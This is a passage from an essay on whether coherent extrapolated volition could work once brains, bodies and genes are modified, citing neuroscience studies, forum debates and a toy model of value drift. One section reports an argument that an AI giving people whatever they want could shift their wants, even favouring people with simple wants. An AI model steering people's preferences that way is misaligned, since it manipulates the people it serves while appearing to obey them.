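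Twenty participants are too few to settle much, but many similar experiments now exist. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) combined 94 papers, with 4,073 participants, on magnetic or electrical stimulation of this region on either side of the head. In the studies of moral judgment, which had 381 participants, the average effect was 0.35 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.57). This would put a typical person under stimulation at roughly the 64th percentile of people without it. The effect on empathy was smaller (0.17) and could easily have been zero, although that estimate is based on only 12 results. This fits the idea that the region helps people understand what others think more than it makes them care.

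Soutschek and Mattes found no sign of publication bias in the wider group of studies that included those on moral judgment, but the individual results don't agree very well. Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues (2016) point out in *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* that stimulation sometimes mainly affects judgments of failed attempts and sometimes mainly those of accidents.

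The effects also depend on where and how researchers stimulate the brain. The review *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* describes two experiments that show this. In *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2015), current in one direction between the two sides of the head reduced blame for failed attempts, while current in the other direction increased blame for successful harms. In *TMS affects moral judgment, showing the role of DLPFC and TPJ* (Jeurissen, Sack and colleagues, 2014), disrupting the right temporoparietal junction made people less utilitarian about impersonal dilemmas, and disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further forward, made them less utilitarian about personal ones. These methods are too crude to give someone a chosen set of morals, and the effects of a single session soon wear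 off.

### Serotonin and implants

Drugs can also affect moral feeling. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. They compared it with a placebo and another drug. According to the abstract of their 2010 paper, reprinted on MindBlog (2010), people on citalopram were more likely to say that killing one person to save five was forbidden, but only when the killing was emotionally vivid. They were also less likely to refuse unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game. The effects were stronger in people who already scored high on empathy, so the drug seems to amplify people's existing concern for others.

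The drug's effects on both tasks are the opposite of those of ventromedial damage. The researchers describe the drug's effects as prosocial, because a player who refuses an unfair offer costs the other player money. But refusing also punishes unfairness, so someone who cares a great deal about fairness could call the same change a moral loss.

In a follow-up, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues found that serotonin and dopamine, another chemical messenger, influence people's aversion to harm in different ways. This supports the idea that brain chemistry affects how much people mind causing pain, but Crockett led both studies, so it is not an independent replication. Many people take citalopram for depression for years, and it would be odd to say they have an alien morality.

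Marc Hauser, a Harvard psychologist, co-wrote the 2007 paper on ventromedial damage and the 2010 papers on magnetic stimulation and citalopram. Harvard Magazine's *Research misconduct by former Harvard professor Marc Hauser reported* (2012) describes an official report that found he had fabricated half the data in one graph in a 2002 paper on learning in monkeys, and falsified the coding of monkeys' responses to sounds. These findings concern his animal research. Studies he had no part in also support the results on brain damage and magnetic stimulation, while the main such study for serotonin is Crockett's follow-up.

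Deep brain stimulation is closer to Fred's implant. Surgeons place electrodes permanently inside the brain, usually to relieve Parkinson's disease or another movement disorder, and a battery-powered device sends current through them. Doctors have described patients who became impulsive, elated or apathetic afterwards. Researchers disagree about how often it changes personality, partly because Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can also change behaviour. Someone's personality can also change without their moral views changing. For example, a patient who becomes reckless with money may still think that theft is wrong.

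Because doctors can turn the current down or off, such a patient can judge each state while in the other. Suppose he approves of his recklessness while the current is on and regrets it while the current is off. CEV would have to start from one of these states, and asking him which he prefers doesn't help if his answer depends on whether the current is on.

### Williams syndrome and a handful of genes

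People with Williams syndrome lack one copy of about 25 neighbouring genes. They are often unusually sociable and trusting with strangers, and most have some degree of intellectual disability. A LessWrong reader used the syndrome to argue that human volitions might not converge. The reader reasoned that if so few genes can affect warmth and altruism so strongly, others could presumably make people much colder, and that learning more facts wouldn't make the two groups' volitions converge. The reader also feared that CEV might harm a minority whose psychology was very different from everyone else's.

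Another participant had come to accept that people's values really differ, and thought groups could live with this if they stopped wanting universal moral standards outside their own territory. But he doubted they would, because people who liked the idea in theory were aghast when he gave examples of even mildly different values.

The argument about genes is right that knowledge can't replace a missing gene, but Williams syndrome is weak evidence that people would disagree about morals. Liking company is different from having a view about what people owe each other. A very sociable woman and a recluse can both think that nobody should have to go to parties. It is also hard to separate the missing genes' effect on sociability from their effect on the intellect, which extrapolation would also change. Nobody knows what a person with Williams syndrome would want with much more knowledge and reasoning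 power.

The syndrome does make it more plausible that a designer could make people more or less attached to others without building new mental mechanisms. Losing a few genes changes how strongly people feel drawn to each other, and the genetic argument for human unity allows for small changes with large effects.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is more troubling for CEV because it involves a lack of concern for other people. *On the possibility to modulate psychopathy traits via non-invasive brain stimulation*, a review of attempts to change the condition, describes its emotional and interpersonal side as an impairment of the processes behind social feeling, including empathy and guilt. Crockett and colleagues suggest that a weak aversion to harming others may contribute to both the calculated aggression and the angrier, reactive aggression found in psychopathy.

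People with psychopathy usually have unimpaired general intelligence and can normally say which acts others consider wrong. Psychologists disagree about how deeply they understand this. Some early interviews with prisoners suggested that those with psychopathy didn't distinguish moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as a dress code. In later tests, prisoners with psychopathy sorted such rules much as other prisoners did. But someone can sort rules correctly without caring about them, so the tests don't settle whether these prisoners understand morality as other people do.

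Researchers also dispute whether people with psychopathy are unable to feel empathy or can feel it but seldom do. This may matter more for CEV than whether they understand the rules, because people who can feel empathy might do so more often if they had thought longer and grown up among others. If people with psychopathy can't feel it, their condition is the nearest natural equivalent of Fred's implant.

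A person with psychopathy has less of an earlier self to restore than Fred or the patients who injured their brains as adults. Those patients had decades of ordinary guilt and sympathy before the injury, and they may remember those feelings and want them back. Psychopathic traits usually appear early in life, so there may be no earlier self whose wishes could justify adding the missing feelings.

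In a LessWrong discussion about what extrapolation would do to psychopaths, one participant suggested that the concern also applies to people with ordinary brains. Many of them want revenge, or want others to follow purity rules, and he wasn't confident that extrapolation would remove those wishes either. That seems fair, but a man who wants revenge may also feel pity and wish he were less angry. CEV could draw on those feelings, whereas someone who lacks pity altogether has no such conflict for it to resolve.

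### From single judgments to a moral framework

Most of these studies found shifts in particular judgments. The patients with ventromedial damage gave different answers to 13 of 50 dilemmas, but still refused to abandon a baby for their own convenience. The people under magnetic stimulation excused some failed attempts at harm but didn't come to approve of harm in general. Saxe, quoted by MIT News, calls moral judgment a "hodgepodge" of competing judgments that only feel like one thing. If so, a change to one part of the brain leaves the others working, and they may be enough to keep most of a person's morals in place.

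The studies also measured quick reactions, while CEV would rely on what people would think after years of reflection. In the experiment on ventromedial damage, participants had at most 25 seconds to answer the final question. None of these experiments can show whether reflection would reduce the differences they found. It might, for example if a patient noticed that his injury had changed his answers and stopped trusting them. But it might also increase the differences, because someone who starts with slightly less horror at killing could build a whole theory on the intuitions that remain.

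Willingness to reconsider is the least studied of the three. The closest test of it in the ventromedial study was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must notice that a sorting rule has changed and drop the old one. Five of the six patients did this normally. But a rule about cards is much easier to give up than a conviction, so the test reveals little about how someone would respond to a good argument against their moral views.

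A designer could change the brain more selectively than injury or illness does. An aneurysm damages whatever is nearby, and the missing genes in Williams syndrome affect intellect as well as sociability. With much better knowledge of the brain than anyone has now, a designer might remove sympathy, or only sympathy towards outsiders, while leaving intelligence and self-control intact. The same modification could make the person proud of the change and unwilling to consider objections. He would then have none of the regret that CEV might use to restore his sympathy.

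Designers could also give the same change to many people at once. Patients with brain injuries live among relatives and neighbours who knew them before the injury and can tell them when they have changed. A thousand people with the same implant would mostly confirm each other's judgments, and if they grew up with it, none of them would remember having felt differently.

The same technology could also make modifications easier to undo than an injury. A cautious designer could include an off switch, keep a record of the person's earlier values, or leave the person's openness to argument untouched. If a modified Fred still wanted to know whether his implant had misled him, the extrapolation could build on that wish, even if he had stopped caring about Steve.

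## How changes to the body could change values

Suppose Fred never gets the implant that removes his sympathy. His brain stays as it was, but he replaces the rest of his body with one that doesn't eat, feel pain or grow old. He would certainly want different things afterwards, since he would no longer need a kitchen or a dentist. That alone needn't be a problem for CEV, because people with the same morals often want different things. It would be more serious if his new body gave him new moral principles.

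### New interests under old principles

Many of Fred's views would change only in how he applied them. If he believed that everybody should have what they need to stay alive, he can still believe that. But he now needs electricity and spare parts instead of bread, so he would regard cutting off someone's power as a very serious wrong. He used to weigh the suffering of pigs against his own liking for bacon. Now that he no longer eats bacon, he might condemn farms he once tolerated.

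He wouldn't want painkillers for himself, but he would want frequent check-ups, because he would no longer feel pain when his body was damaged. The Scientist's *Life without Pain* describes a boy, born unable to feel pain, who bit off part of his tongue without crying and had a fractured skull that nobody knew about until doctors X-rayed him.

A very long life also makes small risks of death more serious. A motorcycle ride with a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by about 21 minutes (40 years divided by a million). For someone with 10,000 years left, the loss would be more than three and a half days. Fred might therefore want to ban motorcycles by the same principle that once led him to accept them, that a pleasure should be worth its dangers.

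Other beliefs could change fundamentally, such as the belief that hurting people is bad. The philosopher Thomas Pogge (2012), answering a question about people who can't feel pain, wrote that hitting or torturing people is wrong partly because it causes pain. On that view, hitting the new Fred would be less wrong than hitting the old one, and Fred could agree without giving up any principle. He would be giving one up if he concluded that other people's pain didn't matter. Similarly, he might still value Steve's life and only notice how short it is. Or people who age might come to seem to him much as mayflies seem to us, and he might think it hardly matters whether Steve dies now or in forty years.

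Asking Fred about people who still have ordinary bodies can show whether his principles have changed. If he agrees that hunger and pain are bad for Steve, and that this gives others a reason to help, his principles are intact, however odd his own life has become. But people tend to adopt principles that suit them. Fred might oppose public hospitals and sincerely believe he is defending self-reliance. CEV is meant to discount such rationalisations, but it can do so only if Fred still wishes to be fair.

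### Whether the body has values of its own

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks that bodies matter to AI more directly. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Embodied cognition is a hot topic in cognitive science* drew attention to his essay, in which he argues that AI should serve the body's values as well as the brain's. The body has thousands of goals, in the sense that a thermostat has the goal of keeping a house within a range of temperatures. These include keeping blood sugar steady and destroying cancer cells, and the brain is unaware of most of them. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight and 0.5 per cent of its cells, so Miller worries that an AI aligned only with brains would leave some 99 per cent of the person unrepresented. One of his examples is a teenager with anorexia who says that she shouldn't eat today, while her body is sending signals that she may soon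 die.

The essay makes a good case that an AI looking after people would need to know a lot about bodies. It doesn't show that a goal, in the sense that a thermostat has one, has any moral claim on us. A tumour has goals in that sense too, since its cells copy themselves and spread, but nobody thinks an AI should compromise with it. We side with the body's defences because the person wants to live. Miller also accepts that the brain's preferences should sometimes override the body's goals, for example when a dying person in severe pain has refused further treatment. He settles such cases by what the person or their family would want, and they form those wishes with their brains.

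CEV can deal with the anorexic girl's case without treating her organs' needs as separate volitions. If she knew more about starvation and were free of the fears she wishes she didn't have, she would very probably want to eat. The extrapolation would include her body's needs as facts for her to take into account.

If so, a new body can change the input to CEV only by changing a mind. It might remove drives such as hunger and lust, which depend partly on hormones and signals from the organs, or sensations that are part of an emotion, such as a turning stomach. It might also give Fred experiences that other people don't share, or lead them to treat him differently. Losing a drive needn't change a person's principles. For example, a man who loses his sex drive during treatment for prostate cancer may find it easier to be faithful, but he has no obvious reason to change his mind about adultery.

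### Disgust and moral judgment

Psychologists have tested the role of bodily feeling in moral judgment most thoroughly with disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, explain that disgust makes a good test because people can feel it at a rotten smell when nobody has done anything wrong, whereas anger is usually a response to wrongdoing. If a bad smell made people condemn an unrelated theft more harshly, the feeling itself would be influencing the judgment.

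Landy and Goodwin combined 50 studies in which researchers made people feel disgusted before or during a test of moral judgment. On average, disgust made the judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of harshness to about the 54th. Studies that found an effect seem more likely to have been published, and correcting for this reduced the estimate to -0.01, which is effectively zero.

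Disgust had seemed to affect moral judgment most when it came from tastes and smells. In an influential experiment from 2011, 57 people drank a bitter herbal tonic, fruit punch or water and then judged six stories, including ones about a man who eats his dead dog and a politician who takes bribes. Those who drank the tonic were harsher by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,137 people at eight universities in the United States and Europe in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. The tonic did disgust those who drank it, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale. But they rated the wrongness of the acts in the stories at 70.7 out of 100, compared with 68.9 among people who drank water and 71.3 among those who drank punch.

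One of the team's analyses did find a small, statistically significant difference of about three points between the tonic and water. Disgust is an unlikely explanation, because people who drank the pleasant punch were at least as harsh as those who drank the tonic. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that drinking anything with a flavour might have the same effect.

People who are easily disgusted tend to be harsher moral judges. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, found a correlation of 0.23 across studies with 72,443 participants, which means the two traits share about 5 per cent of their variation. This doesn't show that disgust causes the harshness, because, as Landy and Goodwin point out, strict people may notice other people's body odour and dog mess more, and so feel disgusted more often. *Re-evaluating moral disgust* (2019) reports that people who are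 sensitive to many other feelings also make more extreme judgments, including non-moral ones. People can also approve of acts that disgust them. In *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, participants found it disgusting but morally good for a nurse to change an elderly patient's soiled sheets.

These experiments made people feel disgust for a few minutes, whereas Fred's new body might remove his disgust permanently, which nobody has tested. Even if this made him more tolerant of some acts, his extrapolated values might not end up further from everyone else's. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in ways that give us reason to distrust them. If disgust at strange food or bodies is one of these values, baseline humans might drop it on reflection and end up with values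 closer to Fred's.

### People who have never felt pain

The few people born unable to feel physical pain are the closest natural equivalent to Fred's new body. *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared such patients with people who feel pain normally. The patients knew just as well how much imagined injuries would hurt, and they were about as likely to see pain in someone's face. But when they watched videos of injuries in which the victim neither grimaced nor cried out, they rated the pain lower and felt less distress than the comparison group did. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, a pattern that did not appear in the comparison group.

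The neurologist Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues later scanned patients' brains while the patients looked at pictures, such as one of a finger caught in shears. According to Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, Danziger had expected a huge difference between the patients and ordinary people, but two regions that normally respond to pain were similarly active in both groups. The patients with more empathy also had more activity in regions along the brain's midline, which help people imagine another person's point of view. Danziger thinks the patients may compare the injury they see to their own emotional pain.

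This is encouraging for CEV. The patients who underestimated pain were mostly making a factual mistake about the victim, and they judged the pain correctly when it was visible in the victim's face. An AI that extrapolated their volitions could always supply that information. However, the condition is very rare, so studies of it can only be small, and these two measured empathy rather than moral judgment.

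Experiments that cause pain have less consistent results. *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments* (Xiao, Zhu and Luo, 2015) found that people hurt with ice rated themselves as more empathetic and judged more sympathetically. In *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016), people judged various offences while holding a hand in ice water, imitation vomit or room-temperature water, and the ice-water group judged most severely. Both results could be true, since sympathy for a victim can make someone harder on the offender, but neither suggests that pain gave anyone a new principle.

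### How others treat a changed body

Fred's looks could also affect his morals by changing how people treat him. *Face beauty or soul beauty?* reports that attractive people receive more trust, more cooperation and more sympathy when they are in pain. *People who seem disgusting seem more immoral* reports the finding in its title. If Fred's new body disgusted his neighbours, they might suspect him of things he hadn't done, and years of this could make him bitter, or loyal only to others like himself. This is plausible, but the studies measured the attitudes of the people judging, so they can't show how such treatment affects the person being judged.

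Virtual reality allows a more direct test. A headset can show someone a body of a different age, size or skin colour that moves as they do, and many people soon feel that it is theirs. In some experiments, white participants showed less implicit racial bias after having a black virtual body. Psychologists measure this bias by how quickly people pair faces with good or bad words. But an earlier experiment found more bias, and later work suggests that the result depends on how others in the virtual scene behave. The sessions also last only minutes, and the speed at which someone pairs faces and words can change without a change in their moral views.

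### Why a thorough change of body would change the brain

In the January 2009 essay *Changing Emotions*, Yudkowsky considers what it would take for a man to become a woman. Even a week in a female body would require new maps of the body in the brain, and a judo expert would have to relearn his throws. Yudkowsky thinks the result would still be a man "wearing a female body like a suit of clothing", with the same desires as before.

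To go further, someone would have to rearrange billions of brain cells. Evolution has produced working male and female brains, but nobody has designed the stages in between, and a brain halfway through the change might not work. The new woman might also be unable to make sense of memories formed in a male brain. Yudkowsky's solution is a more complicated brain that can run in either mode, which no human has ever had. He considers a sex change easy in one respect, because it produces a kind of mind that already exists and has a place in society. A mind with a wholly new emotion would have neither advantage. He considers emotions among the most dangerous things to alter, because after the wrong shift "you won't want to change back."

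A reader who had changed sex objected that Yudkowsky assumed too much about differences between male and female brains. In her experience, gender was about how she wanted to see herself and have others see her, and she compared changing it to changing one's religion. Another reader thought the brain might adapt to new hormones and a new body shape. If they are right, changing sex takes far less engineering than Yudkowsky describes, but it is also a weaker example of how a new body could transform someone's values.

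Yudkowsky's argument works better for bodies that no human brain has evolved to control. If Fred wanted wings or eight arms, his surgeons would probably have to alter his brain so that he could use them. In doing so, they might affect his values by accident, or be tempted to make him enjoy his new body more than he otherwise would. Any change to his morals would then come from the changes to his brain, and the new body would only be the reason for making them.

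### Life without a body

Uploading removes the body. Yudkowsky calls uploading informationally trivial compared with even a week in a female body, because an exact copy of Fred's brain would contain everything the original did. But Fred's brain has always received signals from a heart, gut and skin. The programmers would have to simulate a body for him or adapt the copy to do without one, which would again mean changing the brain.

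People with severe spinal injuries give a rough idea of what happens when many of these signals stop. Early interviews suggested that their emotions had weakened, but later studies mostly found emotions of normal strength. Some nerves from the organs bypass the spinal cord, so these patients' brains still receive some signals from their bodies.

The philosopher Joe Cruz argues in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that AI systems with bodies would come to share the foundations of human morality, such as coordination, sociality and a recognition that resources are shared. Fred would not necessarily lose these foundations along with his body, because something other than a body might also support them. Uploads would have to share computing power and electricity, and they could still want company. Miller adds that the machines running an upload would in effect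 be its new body, which others could damage. Fred would have as much reason as anyone to want rules against such damage.

### Growing up in a different body

An adult who changes his body starts with the values he already had. Fred would remember being hungry and afraid of dying, and if he forgot what pain was like, Steve could remind him. The patients born unable to feel pain have no memories of it, but they grew up with parents and friends who winced and cried, and could learn from them what an injury means to other people.

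A community of people who had never felt pain or grown old, and who rarely met anyone who had, would lack both kinds of help. They might know about pain only as a curious fact about baseline humans. But if their brains were otherwise ordinary, they would know grief, fear and loneliness, and could use these to understand what pain is like, as Danziger's patients seem to do. They could then build on that understanding through time and argument. A new body could make people selfish about food or careless about injuries they can't imagine, but it probably couldn't give them an alien morality unless someone also changed their capacity to care.

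## How values drift over many modifications

A long series of changes might give Fred an alien morality even if no single change did. Suppose he becomes a surgeon and takes a drug that makes him slightly less upset by other people's pain, so that his hands don't shake. His daughter admires his calm and chooses genes for her children that have a somewhat stronger effect. The children find their remaining distress a nuisance and choose genes that reduce it further in their own children. After ten rounds, the family cares no more about a stranger's pain than the Fred with the implant did. Each of them approved of the change they made, and none of them set out to become indifferent, but the original Fred would be horrified by the result.

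CEV's requirement of reflective endorsement is a sensible safeguard for a single modification, but someone who approves of one modification may not approve of the next. Fred may approve of his daughter's choice, and she may approve of her children's, while Fred rejects theirs. If someone runs CEV after the tenth round of modifications, the AI will start from the values of the descendants, who may not regret any of the changes.

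### One approved step after another

The same thing can happen within one person's life. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagines people who can reprogram their own desires. Most people now dislike the idea of making themselves permanently satisfied and never doing anything else. But someone having a bad day might adjust his brain to feel a little better all the time. He then finds permanent bliss less unappealing, so he makes another adjustment. Each change affects how he judges the next one.

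In two LessWrong posts, an AI engineer points out that only the cultural part of human values has changed quickly so far. Genetic engineering and brain implants would let people change the inherited part too, and edited genes have no tendency to change back. Children are now born with ordinary instincts even if their parents are fanatics, but that may not be true of children whose parents have edited genes.

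One of his examples is removing psychopathy. He assumes for the sake of argument that the condition is mostly genetic, that 2 to 4 per cent of people have it, and that doctors can edit the relevant genes shortly after birth. Many people with psychopathy regard the lack of a conscience as an advantage and might refuse the treatment for their children. But they wouldn't want everyone else to become like them, because they do best among trusting people. Society could keep the present mixture or gradually eliminate psychopathy. The engineer expects the other 96 to 98 per cent to choose elimination, which would take a couple of generations. He thinks he would agree with them, but the idea makes him squeamish because it would permanently change what "human values" means.

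The genetic assumption is generous, given how much psychologists still dispute about psychopathy. If it were true, removing the condition would at first make CEV easier, since people would be more likely to agree. But the next generation could apply the same reasoning. Some people would still be colder than the rest, and a population used to more sympathy might come to see them as it once saw psychopaths. This might not be bad, since many people would like to live among kinder neighbours, and a long series of changes can have a good result.

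### How much of this depends on having an aligned AI

The engineer's two posts describe a world in which people have already built a superintelligent AI and aligned it with what they want. The modifications that threaten CEV would happen before anyone runs it, so only part of his argument applies to them.

The part that doesn't apply concerns feedback between the AI and the people. The AI does what people want, but what it builds or teaches also affects what they will want next. The engineer compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever a weathervane on its front points. If the AI's goal is to give people whatever they want, it can change their wants without changing its goal. So it doesn't help to argue, as people often do, that an AI would protect its goals from change, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. The AI might even prefer people whose wants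 are simple and easy to satisfy.

One reader replied that such a clever AI would notice the danger, and that it could at least cure many diseases, prevent anyone from building another superintelligence and then turn itself off. The engineer thinks it would have no reason to do so, because at every stage it would be aligned with the people of that time and not with those who first built it. CEV is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't simply follow people's wishes as they change.

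Gradual change is dangerous even without advanced AI. People could still approve a series of changes one by one, and a majority could edit a minority's traits out of the next generation. The engineer thinks people could remove psychopathy within a few decades without superintelligence. Still, the changes would probably come more slowly than with advanced AI. If a generation takes 25 years, a century allows only four rounds of gene editing. Drugs and implants allow much faster change, since someone who adjusted an implant every month could make 1,200 changes in a century.

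Another reader asked what would keep values changing. If people change their values only to remove contradictions, they will stop once none are left. The engineer replied that people would be able to give themselves any moral instincts they liked, from unshakeable religious faith to something much stranger. His reply shows that they could keep changing their values, but not that they would want to. He also expects that the changes would eventually reach some set of values that prevents further change. A population that engineered itself to be devout, for example, might refuse to alter its faith. Its values would then be stable, but it would have arrived at them more or less by accident.

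Values could also drift inside the extrapolation. The clause about growing up farther together requires the AI to predict how a whole culture would develop. The engineer compares this to forecasting the weather, where small errors soon become large ones. He thinks the AI could predict only a range of possible values beyond a fairly short period. In Yudkowsky's terms, the spread would be large, and the AI is supposed to wait when an extrapolation doesn't converge.

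### A toy model of drift

Simple geometry can illustrate, though not measure, how small changes add up. An arrow of length 1 in a space with a great many dimensions can represent a population's values. Each dimension stands for how much people care about one thing. The cosine of the angle between two arrows measures how similar two sets of values are. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, in which case knowing one set of values doesn't help predict the other.

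Suppose each generation adds a step of length *s* in a random direction. With so many dimensions, each step is almost exactly at right angles to the original arrow and to all the earlier steps. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the arrow after *n* steps is about 1 + *ns*². The part in the original direction still has length 1, so the cosine between the new and original values is about 1/√(1 + *ns*²).

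If two populations start with the same values and drift independently, they share only the original arrow. The cosine between them is about 1/(1 + *ns*²), which falls faster than the cosine between either population and the original arrow. The cosine between the two populations matters more for CEV's coherence check.

With steps of length 0.1, the first generation's values have a cosine of 0.995 with their parents' values, and probably nobody would notice the difference. After 100 generations, the cosine with the original values has fallen to 0.71, and the cosine between the two populations' values is 0.5.

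The result is very different if something pulls the values back. If each generation first moves 10 per cent of the way back to the original values and then adds its random step, the squared distance from the start, *D*, settles where *D* = 0.81*D* + 0.01, which is about 0.053. The cosine with the original values then stays near 0.97 however many generations pass. There might instead be a weak, constant push that adds an extra step of length 0.01 each generation in one direction, which is the same for both populations and at right angles to the original arrow.

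| | Cosine with the original values after 100 generations | After 1,000 | Cosine between the two populations after 100 generations | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps only | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Random steps and a 10 per cent pull back | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random steps and a weak shared push | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

Nobody knows how long a realistic step would be, or whether one generation's changes are independent of the next generation's. The model also allows the arrow to grow, so later steps change its direction less. If each generation shrank the arrow back to length 1 before adding its step, random steps alone would reduce the two cosines to about 0.61 and 0.37 after 100 generations. The number of dimensions makes little difference once it is large. The engineer guesses that human values have about a billion dimensions, because the inherited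 part has to fit in the genome and most of the cultural part would fit in books.

The pull is the most useful part of the model. In ordinary humans, inborn instincts may provide this pull, since each generation starts from much the same feelings whatever its parents believed. Modification could remove the pull as well as make the steps larger. Caution about each change would not replace it. If people halved the length of every step, the cosine would still fall to 0.71, but after 400 generations instead of 100. The engineer likewise argues that conservatism with no fixed reference point only delays the drift. Whether people should create an artificial pull is a question of policy.

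### Why drift looks like progress

Later generations might not notice that anything had gone wrong. In the version of the model with only random steps, the hundredth generation is at a distance of 1 from the first, about 0.71 from the fiftieth, 0.5 from the seventy-fifth, and 0.1 from its own parents. A historian in the hundredth generation who judged the past by that generation's values would conclude that people had been getting steadily better, even though every step was random.

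In *Whither Moral Progress?*, Yudkowsky discusses this argument through two characters from an earlier dialogue. Obert believes in moral progress and points to free speech, democracy and the end of slavery. Subhan answers that if you measure progress only by the difference from your current state, a random walk will also look like inevitable progress. One reply is that people can imagine descendants who are morally better than they are, so they must judge by something other than similarity to themselves. But our idea of a better person comes from our present values, which may be a result of drift.

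The illusion depends on how many dimensions morality has. If it had only one, a random walk would move towards our values about as often as away from them, and history would contain many obvious reversals. *The Illusion of Ethical Progress* explains that with more dimensions a random walk is less likely to return to an earlier state, so it seems to have a direction. In a LessWrong debate, someone who doubted the drift theory asked where the backward steps were. Another participant proposed imagining a million dimensions and a thousand steps, each along one dimension. Hardly any dimension would change twice, so nearly every step would seem to have brought people closer to where they ended up. He ran a simulation that seemed to prove him wrong, but then found a bug in it.

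Readers of the blog Cold Takes raised a similar objection to an essay on making ethical decisions that will look good in hindsight. According to *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, they saw no reason to care how future generations would judge them, because the differences would be "just about random changes".

None of this proves that past moral change was random. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025) outlines a way to test whether it was. He imagines 26 values, such as racial equality and sexual purity, that a society can rate from -1 to +1. If societies really improve, those that start far apart should gradually move towards the same ratings and seldom leave them for long. If moral change is a random walk, no rating should be especially hard to leave, and trends should go in both directions.

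One of Schwitzgebel's readers pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which trends tend to continue, could also look like progress. Schwitzgebel agreed that trends within a culture might last for a long time, and thought comparing cultures would be a better test. But even convergence between cultures wouldn't settle the matter, because societies might all move in the same direction because capitalism rewards it or, as another reader suggested, because larger cooperating groups defeat smaller ones.

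An AI implementing CEV should treat people's approval of their own past modifications as only weak evidence that the modifications were good. Fred's descendants might describe him as an oversensitive man who let strangers' troubles upset him. If the AI asked them to look back over ten rounds of changes, they would sincerely describe an improvement, but they could be wrong.

### Selection among modified minds

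Some changes would also spread because they help people to compete. Sotala illustrates this with a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put RNA from a virus in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a new dish, and repeated the process. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and the strands that copied themselves fastest soon outnumbered the others. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units of genetic code to 220.

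Sotala fears that technology could do something similar to people. Friendship, music and storytelling persist partly because minds that enjoy them have done well under the conditions humans have lived in. If people could redesign their minds, those who gave up such things might do better. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worries that the most successful uploads may be those that do only repetitive work. Employers could copy the best workers and ignore the rest. Bostrom also imagines people letting unconscious programs take over their arithmetic, then their use of language and finally their personal decisions, until they have no conscious experience left.

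Copying could make selection extremely fast. If an upload and all its copies kept copying themselves, there would be more than a billion of them after thirty doublings. Minds that preferred not to copy themselves would soon be a tiny minority, even if nobody had harmed them or changed their values.

Competition also limits which moral improvements people can safely make. The engineer's other example is a change that would stop people from seeing their enemies as less than human. Seeing them that way makes it easier to kill in war, so a country that simply removed this ability would tend to lose to one that kept it. He therefore suggests a conditional version, in which people could dehumanise only a group that had already dehumanised someone else. If everybody had this modification, nobody would start, except through a serious misunderstanding or a successful campaign of lies. An unmodified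 enemy would gain only a brief advantage, because the modified people could soon do the same. The proposal would require much finer control over the brain than anyone has, but it shows that a designer can take competition into account.

In the toy model, the weak shared push represents selection. After 1,000 generations, the two populations' values have almost nothing in common with their ancestors' values but are similar to each other, with a cosine of 0.91. CEV checks whether people's volitions agree with each other, so descendants who had all adapted to the same pressures might pass easily. The AI would then act on values that the first generation would have rejected.

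The comparison with RNA can mislead because people, unlike RNA, can foresee a bad outcome and make rules against it. Bostrom has suggested that evolution could be controlled by a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level of world order. Sotala doubts that this would work and expects humanity to disappear eventually. One of his readers answered that human development had so far gone in the opposite direction from Spiegelman's RNA, and that the present isn't so pleasant that we should want to preserve all of it.

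The spread of farming is a more relevant precedent. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum points out that nobody decided that farming should replace hunting and gathering, or that states, epidemics and stricter social hierarchies should follow. The contributor concludes that no generation really chooses the future while competition or random drift remains strong. But the people who went through this transition kept their human brains, and we can still understand most of what they cared about.

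### Whether drift is a loss

Some people think value drift is acceptable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel says human values have always changed and will keep changing along with technology. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is all right, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'.

A critic on LessWrong calls this attitude "value deathism". People who believe death is unavoidable often persuade themselves that it is also good, and he thinks Hanson and Goertzel make the same mistake about drift. Whether we can prevent something is a separate question from whether we should welcome it. He adds that gradual change seems more natural than sudden change but can end in the same place. A future that contains little we value is a loss by our standards, however slowly it came about.

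Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that everybody's values change at puberty, and asked whether adults are worse off because they care about sex. Another said that he wanted future decisions to be made by people who had seen what the future was like, even if he wasn't one of them. A third argued that losing some of the values of modern, educated Westerners would be much less serious than losing those common to all human civilisations, such as not stabbing someone who has just saved your life.

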